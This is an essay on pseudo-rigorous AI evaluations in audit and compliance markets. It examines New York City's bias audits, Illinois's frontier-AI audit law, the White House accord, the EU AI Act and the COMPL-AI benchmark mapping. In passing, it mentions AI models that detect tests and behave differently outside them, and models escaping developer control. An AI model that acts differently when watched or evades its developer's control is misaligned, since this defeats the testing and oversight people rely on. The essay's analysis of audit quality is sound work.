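# Keeping pseudo-rigorous evaluations out of AI compliance and audit markets

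## What an AI assurance market is, and what makes an evaluation pseudo-rigorous

AI assurance is the business of examining AI systems, or the companies that build and use them, for people who cannot do so themselves. Accounting firms, specialist auditors and nonprofit testing groups produce reports, scores or certificates that regulators or customers may then rely on.

AI assurance is a young trade. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that assurance work was already under way in Britain and elsewhere, but was fragmented and largely ad hoc. A year later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that safety testing still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation with outside evaluators. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*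 (2026). Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

This kind of demand can grow faster than the available methods improve. A company that needs a certificate by a deadline can often get one even if nobody has shown that the underlying test works, and that certificate looks much the same as one based on a validated test.

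### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, first compiled it for manufactured goods, and their *Conformity assessment* (2020) contains the current definitions.

An evaluation is a test or study that produces evidence about how an AI system behaves, whether or not it ends in a verdict. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a typical case, in which outside groups test the company's models for risky capabilities in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Some evaluations follow a fixed script, while others are more open-ended. For example, a speaker on a podcast from Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, described giving an expert a system to see what they could do with it in ten hours.

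In an audit, an auditor examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits that cover their recommendation and moderation algorithms. An auditor may run evaluations, or may only read documents and interview staff.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. A company can obtain a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC caution that such a statement does not by itself give any contractual or other legal guarantee.

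Accreditation is a formal finding by an accreditation body that a certifier is competent for a defined task, such as issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. California is building a similar system. Its SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, 2026). Under the ISO/IEC definition, an accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance.

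Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets specified requirements. A company that checks its own chatbot against a published standard and declares a match has carried out a conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC call first-party work. A customer who checks a supplier's chatbot before buying it does second-party work. Third-party work must be done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. An outside consultant who acts under the company's control still counts as first-party. This distinction matters for AI because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. A company that selects a vendor doesn't necessarily control it, but the selection is a reason to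 check whether it does.

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, which an outside party gives to people who rely on that claim. Accountants use the standard ISAE 3000 for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Shea Brown recommends it for AI in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), though he runs the audit firm BABL AI and so has a stake in the matter. Under the standard, a practitioner can give "reasonable" assurance by stating a positive opinion, or weaker "limited" assurance by stating only whether anything came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. A hurried reader could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

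### The chain from a rule to a reader

A simple hypothetical example can show where the confidence in a certificate comes from. A company sells a customer-service agent, a language-model program that answers customers' messages and can act on their accounts. An assessor sends the agent 200 prompts, and a second language model, the "AI judge", marks the replies. The assessor turns the marks into a score of 94 out of 100 and certifies the agent as "safe".

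Several groups of people connect a legal duty to a buyer who trusts a certificate. Each group vouches for something while accepting something else without checking it.

| Link | What the people there vouch for | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rule (legislators, or a customer drafting a contract) | An outside check is worth demanding | Somebody knows how to carry out such a check |
| Standard (a committee of experts) | Meeting the listed requirements amounts to what the rule demands | A workable test exists for each requirement |
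| Accreditation (an accreditation body) | The auditor is competent and impartial for a defined task | The usual method for that task gives right answers |
| Audit (the auditor or certifier) | The evidence satisfies the criteria | The tests measured what their labels suggest |
| Test (the evaluator) | These prompts drew these replies, and the judge gave these marks | The prompts resemble real use and the judge marks correctly |
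| Report (its author) | The summary matches the findings | Readers will notice the scope and the limits |
| Reliance (a buyer, regulator or court) | Nothing; they act on the report | Everything above |

Only the evaluator in this chain observes the agent. If the AI judge wrongly passes any polite reply, even one that gives a stranger another customer's address, the auditor will still find a complete log and a passing score. The accreditation body will find a well-trained auditor, and the buyer will find a certificate from an accredited firm. All of them may have done their jobs by the usual standards, but the buyer's confidence is still unfounded.

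Real chains also have missing links, as Brown's account of the first audits under the Digital Services Act shows. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000, and the large accounting firms coped well with questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a risk-management process and followed its own policies. But they found hardly any criteria for assessing how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to write its own from the text of the law. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, but somebody still has to write them. An auditor who both writes and applies the criteria does the work of two links in the chain, with no other party between them.

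Lawmakers can limit how much an audit result counts. Under SB 813, a defendant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may cite an audit done to a standard identified under the statute, and the court must treat it as relevant but not conclusive. The statute also disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system and does not require companies to hire an IVO. These provisions protect a careful reader more than they protect a shop owner who sees the word "safe" on a vendor's website.

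### Paperwork, behaviour and effects

Certificates with similar wording can cover a company's paperwork and processes, the behaviour of a system, or the effects of using it. For the customer-service agent, the paperwork would include a written policy for handing difficult cases to a human. The agent's behaviour is what it writes and does when a message arrives. Its effects are what happens to customers, such as whether they get the refunds they are owed or give up.

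Evidence about one of these transfers poorly to the others. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so a certificate to it shows that the organisation runs a conforming management system. Brown points out that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, and that a management audit will not catch it. Inferring effects from behaviour is no safer. An agent could answer every test prompt impeccably and still leave customers worse off, because the people with the hardest problems abandon the chat or because staff stop checking its work. Finding this out requires studying the people, for example by comparing customers who had the agent with similar customers who did not.

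Legal definitions do not always keep these apart. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law, which seems to mean mostly paperwork. Yet it selects IVOs for their skill in assessing the risks that an AI system or model poses, which suggests behaviour and perhaps effects. Some researchers want a single assessment to cover the whole range. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists five design requirements for an assurance method, including coverage of both process and outcomes, and empirical evidence from its designers that the method is usable and effective. Few people would think to ask for such evidence about the method when they already have a certificate.

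### The gap between the score and the claim

A pseudo-rigorous evaluation looks like a measurement but lacks evidence that its results support the claims people base on them. It can have a precise score, a pass threshold and references to a recognised framework, but none of these shows that the score supports the claim.

In the example, the claim is that the agent is "safe". The score of 94 supports that claim only if the 200 prompts resemble what customers will send, including hostile prompts, and the AI judge marks replies as careful people would. Nobody in the example has checked either assumption. Good answers to test prompts must also predict good conduct over a long exchange in which the agent can take actions. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop which concluded that many existing practices suit such systems badly. The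 agent might also behave differently under test. Axios describes evaluators struggling to work out how a model that can detect the test would behave outside it. Validity theory, the study of when a test result supports a given interpretation, deals with how to gather evidence on such points.

None of the outward marks is a fault in itself. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that test suites, thresholds and grading rules form part of a system's compliance evidence and that auditors must be able to inspect them. That seems right but insufficient. With good records, an auditor can reconstruct how the 94 came about and may even get 94 again by rerunning the test. A repeatable score is reliable in the technical sense, but the test may still be measuring politeness instead of what it was meant to measure.

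Fraud needs different treatment from pseudo-rigour. If the assessor never sent the prompts, or changed a score of 84 to 94, that is fraud, and the report misstates what happened. A pseudo-rigorous report can be accurate in every detail.

An honest exploratory test may have just as little evidence behind it, but the testers say so and claim little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took this position in an early post on third-party testing. It presented evaluations as snapshots of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and judged the science "too nascent" for them to certify that a system is safe. There would be little wrong with the assessor's claim in the example if it had been "we tried 200 prompts and an AI judge objected to few of the replies".

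A sound test can also be oversold. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. People often use its results to support inflated claims about AI reasoning in general. The paper advises policymakers to check whether what a company claimed matches what the evaluators tested. Overselling shades into pseudo-rigour, since the inflated claim also lacks support, but it is easier to correct. An editor can narrow the claim about reasoning to one about science questions, which the benchmark supports, whereas narrowing "safe" to what the 200 prompts support leaves almost nothing except a description of the test.

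A test is therefore pseudo-rigorous only in relation to the claim it is used to support. The same 200 prompts might work well as a quick check for crude faults before release. The label can also stop applying. If researchers later showed that scores on this test predict harmful incidents in service, the score of 94 would become evidence about the risk of such incidents.

The label "pseudo-rigorous" describes the quality of an evaluation's evidence, whatever the assessor's intent. Some assessors may sincerely believe in their tests, and a definition based on intent would exclude their evaluations even though their certificates mislead people just as badly. The label also doesn't imply that the agent is dangerous. The agent may be as safe as certified, but the certificate is still a poor reason to believe it is.

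### Audit-washing

*AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) warned about the effects of weak audits at a time when governments were adopting or considering mandatory audits of algorithms. The term "audit-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", in which a company takes credit for environmental work it has not done. According to the German Marshall Fund's summary of the paper, a poor audit is "at best meaningless and at worst even excuses harms" that it claims to reduce. Excusing harms is the more serious problem, because a company can hold up a bad audit report in response to questions about its system that it would otherwise have to answer.

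Audit-washing and pseudo-rigour overlap but differ. Audit-washing concerns how a company benefits from a weak audit, whatever the weakness is. Even a careful audit with sound measurements can serve this purpose if the question it answers is trivial. Pseudo-rigour is a defect in the evidence, whether or not the company uses the report.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the young AI auditing field, opens with the remark that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point" and recommends formal evaluation of the auditors, perhaps with accreditation. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), credits Goodman and Trehu with coining "audit-washing" and reports that the people it consulted were divided on whether independent audits were possible before agreed criteria existed.

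Evaluation methods have not caught up since. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights nonprofit, acknowledged in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that despite the research and guidance now available, it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The centre thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concedes that without technical standards for evaluating the most capable models, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

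People disagree about whether to mandate audits before the methods work. NTIA heard the argument for waiting but still recommended required audits for designated high-risk systems, along with government support for independent evaluation. It reasoned that the scope of an audit should depend partly on how mature the available methods are.

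## How legal duties create demand for audits: from New York City to Illinois

When NTIA recommended mandatory audits in 2024, New York City already had a mandate in force. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening job applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Researchers have since counted the employers that complied, read the published audits and reanalyzed their figures, so this is one of the few AI audit duties with measured results.

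A law of this kind creates buyers who may not care what the audit finds. An employer that wants to keep its screening software must have a report, and any report that meets the law's wording will do, so that wording sets the minimum an auditor has to deliver. Suppose one auditor offers to follow new hires for a year and check whether the software's scores predicted how well they worked. Another offers to calculate the required percentages from a spreadsheet within a week. Both reports would satisfy the law, but the year-long study costs far more and could reveal a problem the employer would have to act on. Most employers would presumably choose the spreadsheet, and the more careful auditor would have to do less work or find other customers.

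Some buyers want more than the minimum. A company that fears a discrimination lawsuit may pay for a deeper study, and customers who can tell a good audit from a poor one may insist on the good one. Where neither pressure exists, auditors have little to compete on except price and speed. This last claim is an inference from economic reasoning, but the evidence from New York fits it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 published audits and found that nearly all of them covered only the demographic categories the law lists. Almost no auditor looked at age or disability, where hiring discrimination is also a long-standing concern.

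### What New York City requires

The city enacted the law in December 2021. After two delays, enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge. The agency had briefed audit sellers two months earlier, and its slides from that briefing are titled *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

An employer covered by the law must commission an audit of its hiring software every year, post a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the agency's rules, software meets this test if its output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides them. Two employers could therefore use the same model and have different legal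 duties, because one gives the score slightly less weight than the interview.

The required measurement is simple. For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants whom the software advances. The auditor then compares it with the rate of the most-selected group:

**impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group**

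Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. US enforcement agencies have long used 0.80 as a rough threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. If the software had advanced only 57 women, the ratio would have been 0.76, which the agencies would generally have treated as evidence of adverse impact.

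Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.76, or 0.3, satisfies the law by publishing the number, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the impact ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure whether the software picks good employees. A tool that ignored every application and tossed a coin would advance about half of each group and score close to 1, the best possible result, but it would be worthless for hiring. A tool that predicted job performance well might score 0.7. Federal employment law requires an employer to show that a selection test is job-related if it has a disparate impact. An auditor could check whether a tool is job-related by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance at work, but Local Law 144 does not require anyone to do so.

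The ratio is a reasonable measure of one kind of disparity. It becomes pseudo-rigorous when an employer or vendor uses it to support a broader claim, for example that a hiring tool is fair or free of bias. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not report the number of applicants in each group.

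The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In some of these reports, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. An impact ratio computed from random scores doesn't measure how the hiring tool treats people. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Real records had problems too. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. For tools that score candidates, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The official impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the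 top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.33.

The most common problem is that some applicants do not state their race or sex, which affected 83% of the audits. In the example with 200 men and 150 women, suppose that another 50 applicants left the question blank. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30 and their impact ratio 0.60. If all 50 were women and it advanced them, the rate would be 110 ÷ 200 = 0.55 and the ratio 1.10. The audit would publish a ratio of 0.80, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.10.

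Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In 70% of cases, the impact ratio could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this scenario is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, and employers publish the ratio without a margin of error.

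Auditors applied the formula inconsistently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the comparison group is the one with the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Auditors had differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor also marked tools as having "passed" various standards, sometimes when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had marked a tool as "failed".

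### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that only a few employers posted anything. The researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed something.

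| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Just 11 employers had published both documents. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

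Wright and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a visible report is violating the law, so these figures should not be read as a 95% violation rate. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, posted it where nobody can find it, or notified applicants by email. Only some of these are violations, and the researchers call the situation in which outsiders cannot tell which applies "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them.

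A later state audit suggests that at least some of the silence was unlawful. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, published the audit in December 2025. It covered the city agency's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

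Part of the trouble was that enforcement depended on complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain about a missing audit. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled most when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. DCI Consulting adds that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, so demand for audits may grow.

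### What low compliance shows about audit quality

Low compliance shows that a legal duty creates few buyers when nobody enforces it, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the audits. That evidence comes from reading the audits themselves. Even if every employer in the city had complied, the impact ratio would still contain no information about job performance.

Low compliance affects what readers can infer from the published audits, because employers choose which ones to post. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many tools, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several mentioned clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing ratios below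 0.8 in two categories, though they could not establish why.

An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing a poor audit result. The researchers calculate that the fine for breaking Local Law 144 cannot exceed $547,500 a year, while a published low impact ratio could help a plaintiff or a federal agency in a much more expensive case. The study cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but its figures are what one would expect if they did.

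Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger, later collection of audits, running to November 2024, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier count less than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if any one of them is low. Still, unflattering numbers reached the public more often than the first reports suggested.

This record offers some support for early mandates. Publication gave outsiders the numbers they needed to expose the weaknesses, and Wright and colleagues credit the law with making more information about hiring tools public. I find it hard to see the same benefit for applicants. The students who searched for reports found them confusing, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

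### Illinois and the audit of a company's own framework

Illinois chose to regulate the outcome of AI use in hiring. Amendments to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The state chose to require an audit for the most capable AI models instead.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of companies that develop frontier AI, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had sought audit clauses in the earlier California and New York laws, but legislators dropped them, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. The Illinois bill met little opposition, passing the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to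 LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The sponsor filed the first floor amendment on 11 May, and the bill had passed both houses by 29 May.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets this definition if that is later.

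The section that determines most of what the audit covers requires a developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes the developer's approach to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous levels of capability, tests for them and uses outside assessors. The developer must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments. The statute does not prescribe the tests or the thresholds.

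So the audit mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. Suppose a developer's framework treats any model that scores below 60% on a 200-question biology quiz as unable to help build a weapon. An auditor could confirm that staff gave the model the quiz, recorded a score of 55%, followed the approval procedure and published an accurate summary. The company would have complied. But the audit clause doesn't clearly require the auditor to investigate whether a score of 55% means that the model can't help build a weapon.

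The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an audit of compliance with the section arguably has to cover that prohibition. An auditor who knew that the quiz was a poor guide might then object to a public statement that the model was safe. But the prohibition exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer using the same flawed quiz as its competitors would have a decent defence.

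An adherence audit can be useful. A company under commercial pressure might skip a promised test or release a model before its safety staff have finished their work, and an outside auditor with access to the records could catch that. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a shift from self-reporting to verification, which is fair as long as readers know what the auditor verified. But because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less.

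The Act also sets few requirements for who may conduct an audit. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, but does not need a licence, an exam or accreditation. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have spent decades working out what similar language means in their field, but each auditor of frontier AI will have to decide how to interpret it. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer selects and pays the auditor.

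The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, from which it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The explanation of methods is valuable because it lets outside experts criticise them, but they will have much less chance to do so if the developer redacts those passages.

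A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers the share is many times smaller. The penalty section applies only to developers, so an auditor who does a worthless audit risks no fine under it.

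### The White House accord and Congress

A commitment without legal force can also create demand for audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to the accord's text, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls worked, and to have a board committee review the auditors' reports.

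On paper, this audit is harder than the one Illinois requires. The auditor has to check whether a control works, not just whether a company followed its framework, and in principle that takes evidence that the control stops the harm it is meant to stop. In practice, the accord leaves nearly everything about the audit open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it defines neither who is qualified to assess the companies nor what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but her observation about the accord is correct.

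Sellers reacted quickly. Within six weeks, the accounting firm EY had published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which advises company directors. Desai also describes a new joint product from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines a conventional review of a firm's controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. The product may turn out to be good, but these firms are preparing to meet demand for audits when nobody has yet specified the minimum an audit must cover.

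The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, and members of Congress have been drafting bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contained a section on audits by independent verification organisations, which California's SB 813 also provides for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July and has since been revised. Transformer, in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), counted it among three major proposals, and none of them had become law by 4 December. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

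A federal law could also change the Illinois market. Under SB 315, a developer may comply by following a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent, if that regime includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. If Congress wrote a weaker audit requirement, Illinois could refuse to designate the federal regime.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the European Union

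The EU's AI Act relies far less on outside auditors than many people think. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment before such a system goes on the market, but the provider can often carry out the assessment itself.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it under the Act |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and similar uses | The provider |
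| High-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise normally a notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | A notified body, as part of the product's existing approval |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The provider, which must run evaluations that include adversarial testing |

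New York City and the EU regulate hiring tools differently, but neither approach guarantees a valid test. In New York City, an employer must have an independent auditor calculate a narrow statistic. The EU holds the vendor to a much broader set of requirements, including accuracy, data quality and human oversight, but may let the vendor judge for itself whether it has met them.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. It requires providers to evaluate such models using state-of-the-art methods, but not to hire an outside evaluator. Some demand for outside evaluators comes instead from the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree to use independent external evaluators in many cases. Because qualified evaluators may be scarce, the code makes an exception when a company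 has searched for them and found none.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. As adopted in 2024, the Act also set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the supporting standards were late. Postponement is one way to handle duties that would take effect before the methods they depend on are ready, but it leaves people without the promised protection in the meantime.

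### How large the demand is

Companies have bought few audits under these laws. Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports from 11 auditors over about 16 months in New York, an average of four each. They located audits for roughly 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Auditors may have done more work that their clients never published. Even so, an auditor with a handful of clients who each want a cheap annual report can hardly pay for a study of whether hiring scores predict job performance.

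The market for frontier audits will have even fewer buyers, but much richer ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that there are currently about five frontier developers. It suggests that with so few, the government could assess the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. But it acknowledges that a government evaluator would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every major release. Under the framework it discusses, a developer could release a model if the evaluators missed their deadline.

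Time and expertise will probably limit audits in Illinois more than money will, since a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford a serious audit. MultiState estimates that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half from the law's passage to build auditing capacity. Auditors could use that time to find out which tests of dangerous capabilities work, but SB 315 only requires developers to have hired an auditor by then.

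## How untested methods gain standing through the language of compliance

Illinois requires auditors of frontier AI to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so a lot will depend on which tests auditors come to accept. Auditors can adopt a test because researchers tried it on cases with known answers, found that it worked, and published the error rate. But a test can also gain acceptance through a series of small endorsements from people who never checked it.

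An untested evaluation often starts to gain standing when its seller describes it in the words of a law. Someone then publishes a crosswalk, a table matching the evaluation's items to the law's clauses. A buyer adds the evaluation to a checklist, other frameworks cite it, and auditors and courts eventually treat it as normal practice. This sequence is a reconstruction from separate cases, and a given evaluation may skip a step or get stuck at one.

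### Legal vocabulary

The assessor who gave a customer-service agent 94 out of 100, based on 200 prompts and an AI judge, could sell the same test to makers of high-risk systems as an "Article 15 robustness assessment". Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, so the new name makes the test sound like something the law requires, even though the prompts and the judge haven't changed.

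A label can describe an audit accurately without providing evidence that the audit's method works. *BABL AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes the firm's audits of hiring software for New York's Local Law 144. In the terms of British government guidance, the audits are "simultaneously 'Compliance Audits', 'Certifications', and 'Bias Audits.'" All three labels may be correct, but they classify the service and have no bearing on whether an impact ratio detects unfair hiring.

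The customer's lawyer has little reason to ask for validation. Her job is to establish that the product satisfies the wording of the law, and the label helps her do that. A validation study might also produce an embarrassing document that an opponent could later demand in court.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders regard these as marks of a proper organisation, whether or not they improve the work. An organisation that describes itself in approved vocabulary gains legitimacy, which brings money and customers. If the procedures get in the way, managers "decouple" them from the work, keeping them on paper while staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan also predicted that such organisations would try to minimise inspection, because inspectors might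 notice the gap between procedure and practice.

This theory explains well why a new name can raise a test's standing, but it fits New York's employers less well. If a bias audit were an easy way to look respectable, employers should have displayed theirs, yet few posted a report that students could find. The theory's prediction about inspection fits these employers better, since an audit that ends in a published number is an inspection. Meyer and Rowan drew many of their examples from schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to measure. Ceremony should protect a seller less when an outsider can easily measure whether the product works.

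### How COMPL-AI turned the AI Act into benchmarks

A crosswalk goes further than a label because it ties particular tests to particular clauses. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) built one for the EU AI Act in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They collected every requirement in the Act that could apply to a large language model and sorted them under the Act's six ethical principles. They then translated each requirement into a property that AI researchers already study, picked benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for it, and ran the benchmarks on 12 models.

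| What the Act asks for | What COMPL-AI measures |
|---|---|
| People know that they are dealing with an AI | Whether the model denies being human in 74 scenarios, some of them misleading |
| Resistance to attempts to manipulate the system | Responses to hand-written attack prompts and 14 rule-following scenarios |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Whether the model reproduces passages from copyrighted books |
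| Output that the system's users can interpret | How closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Information that helps explain the output | Nothing, because no adequate tool exists |
| Outcomes that are easy to correct or reverse | Nothing, because no clear definition or benchmark exists |
| Human oversight | Nothing, because the requirement concerns the whole system and the suite tests only the model |

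These matches vary a lot in strength. A model that claims to be human plainly fails to disclose that it is an AI. The copyright match is looser, since a company with no copyright policy could still have a model that happens not to reproduce books. The match for interpretable output is looser again. A model could be right in 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence, while a bank employee still has no idea why the model rejected a loan application. Guldimann and colleagues concede that their measure misses some aspects of interpretability.

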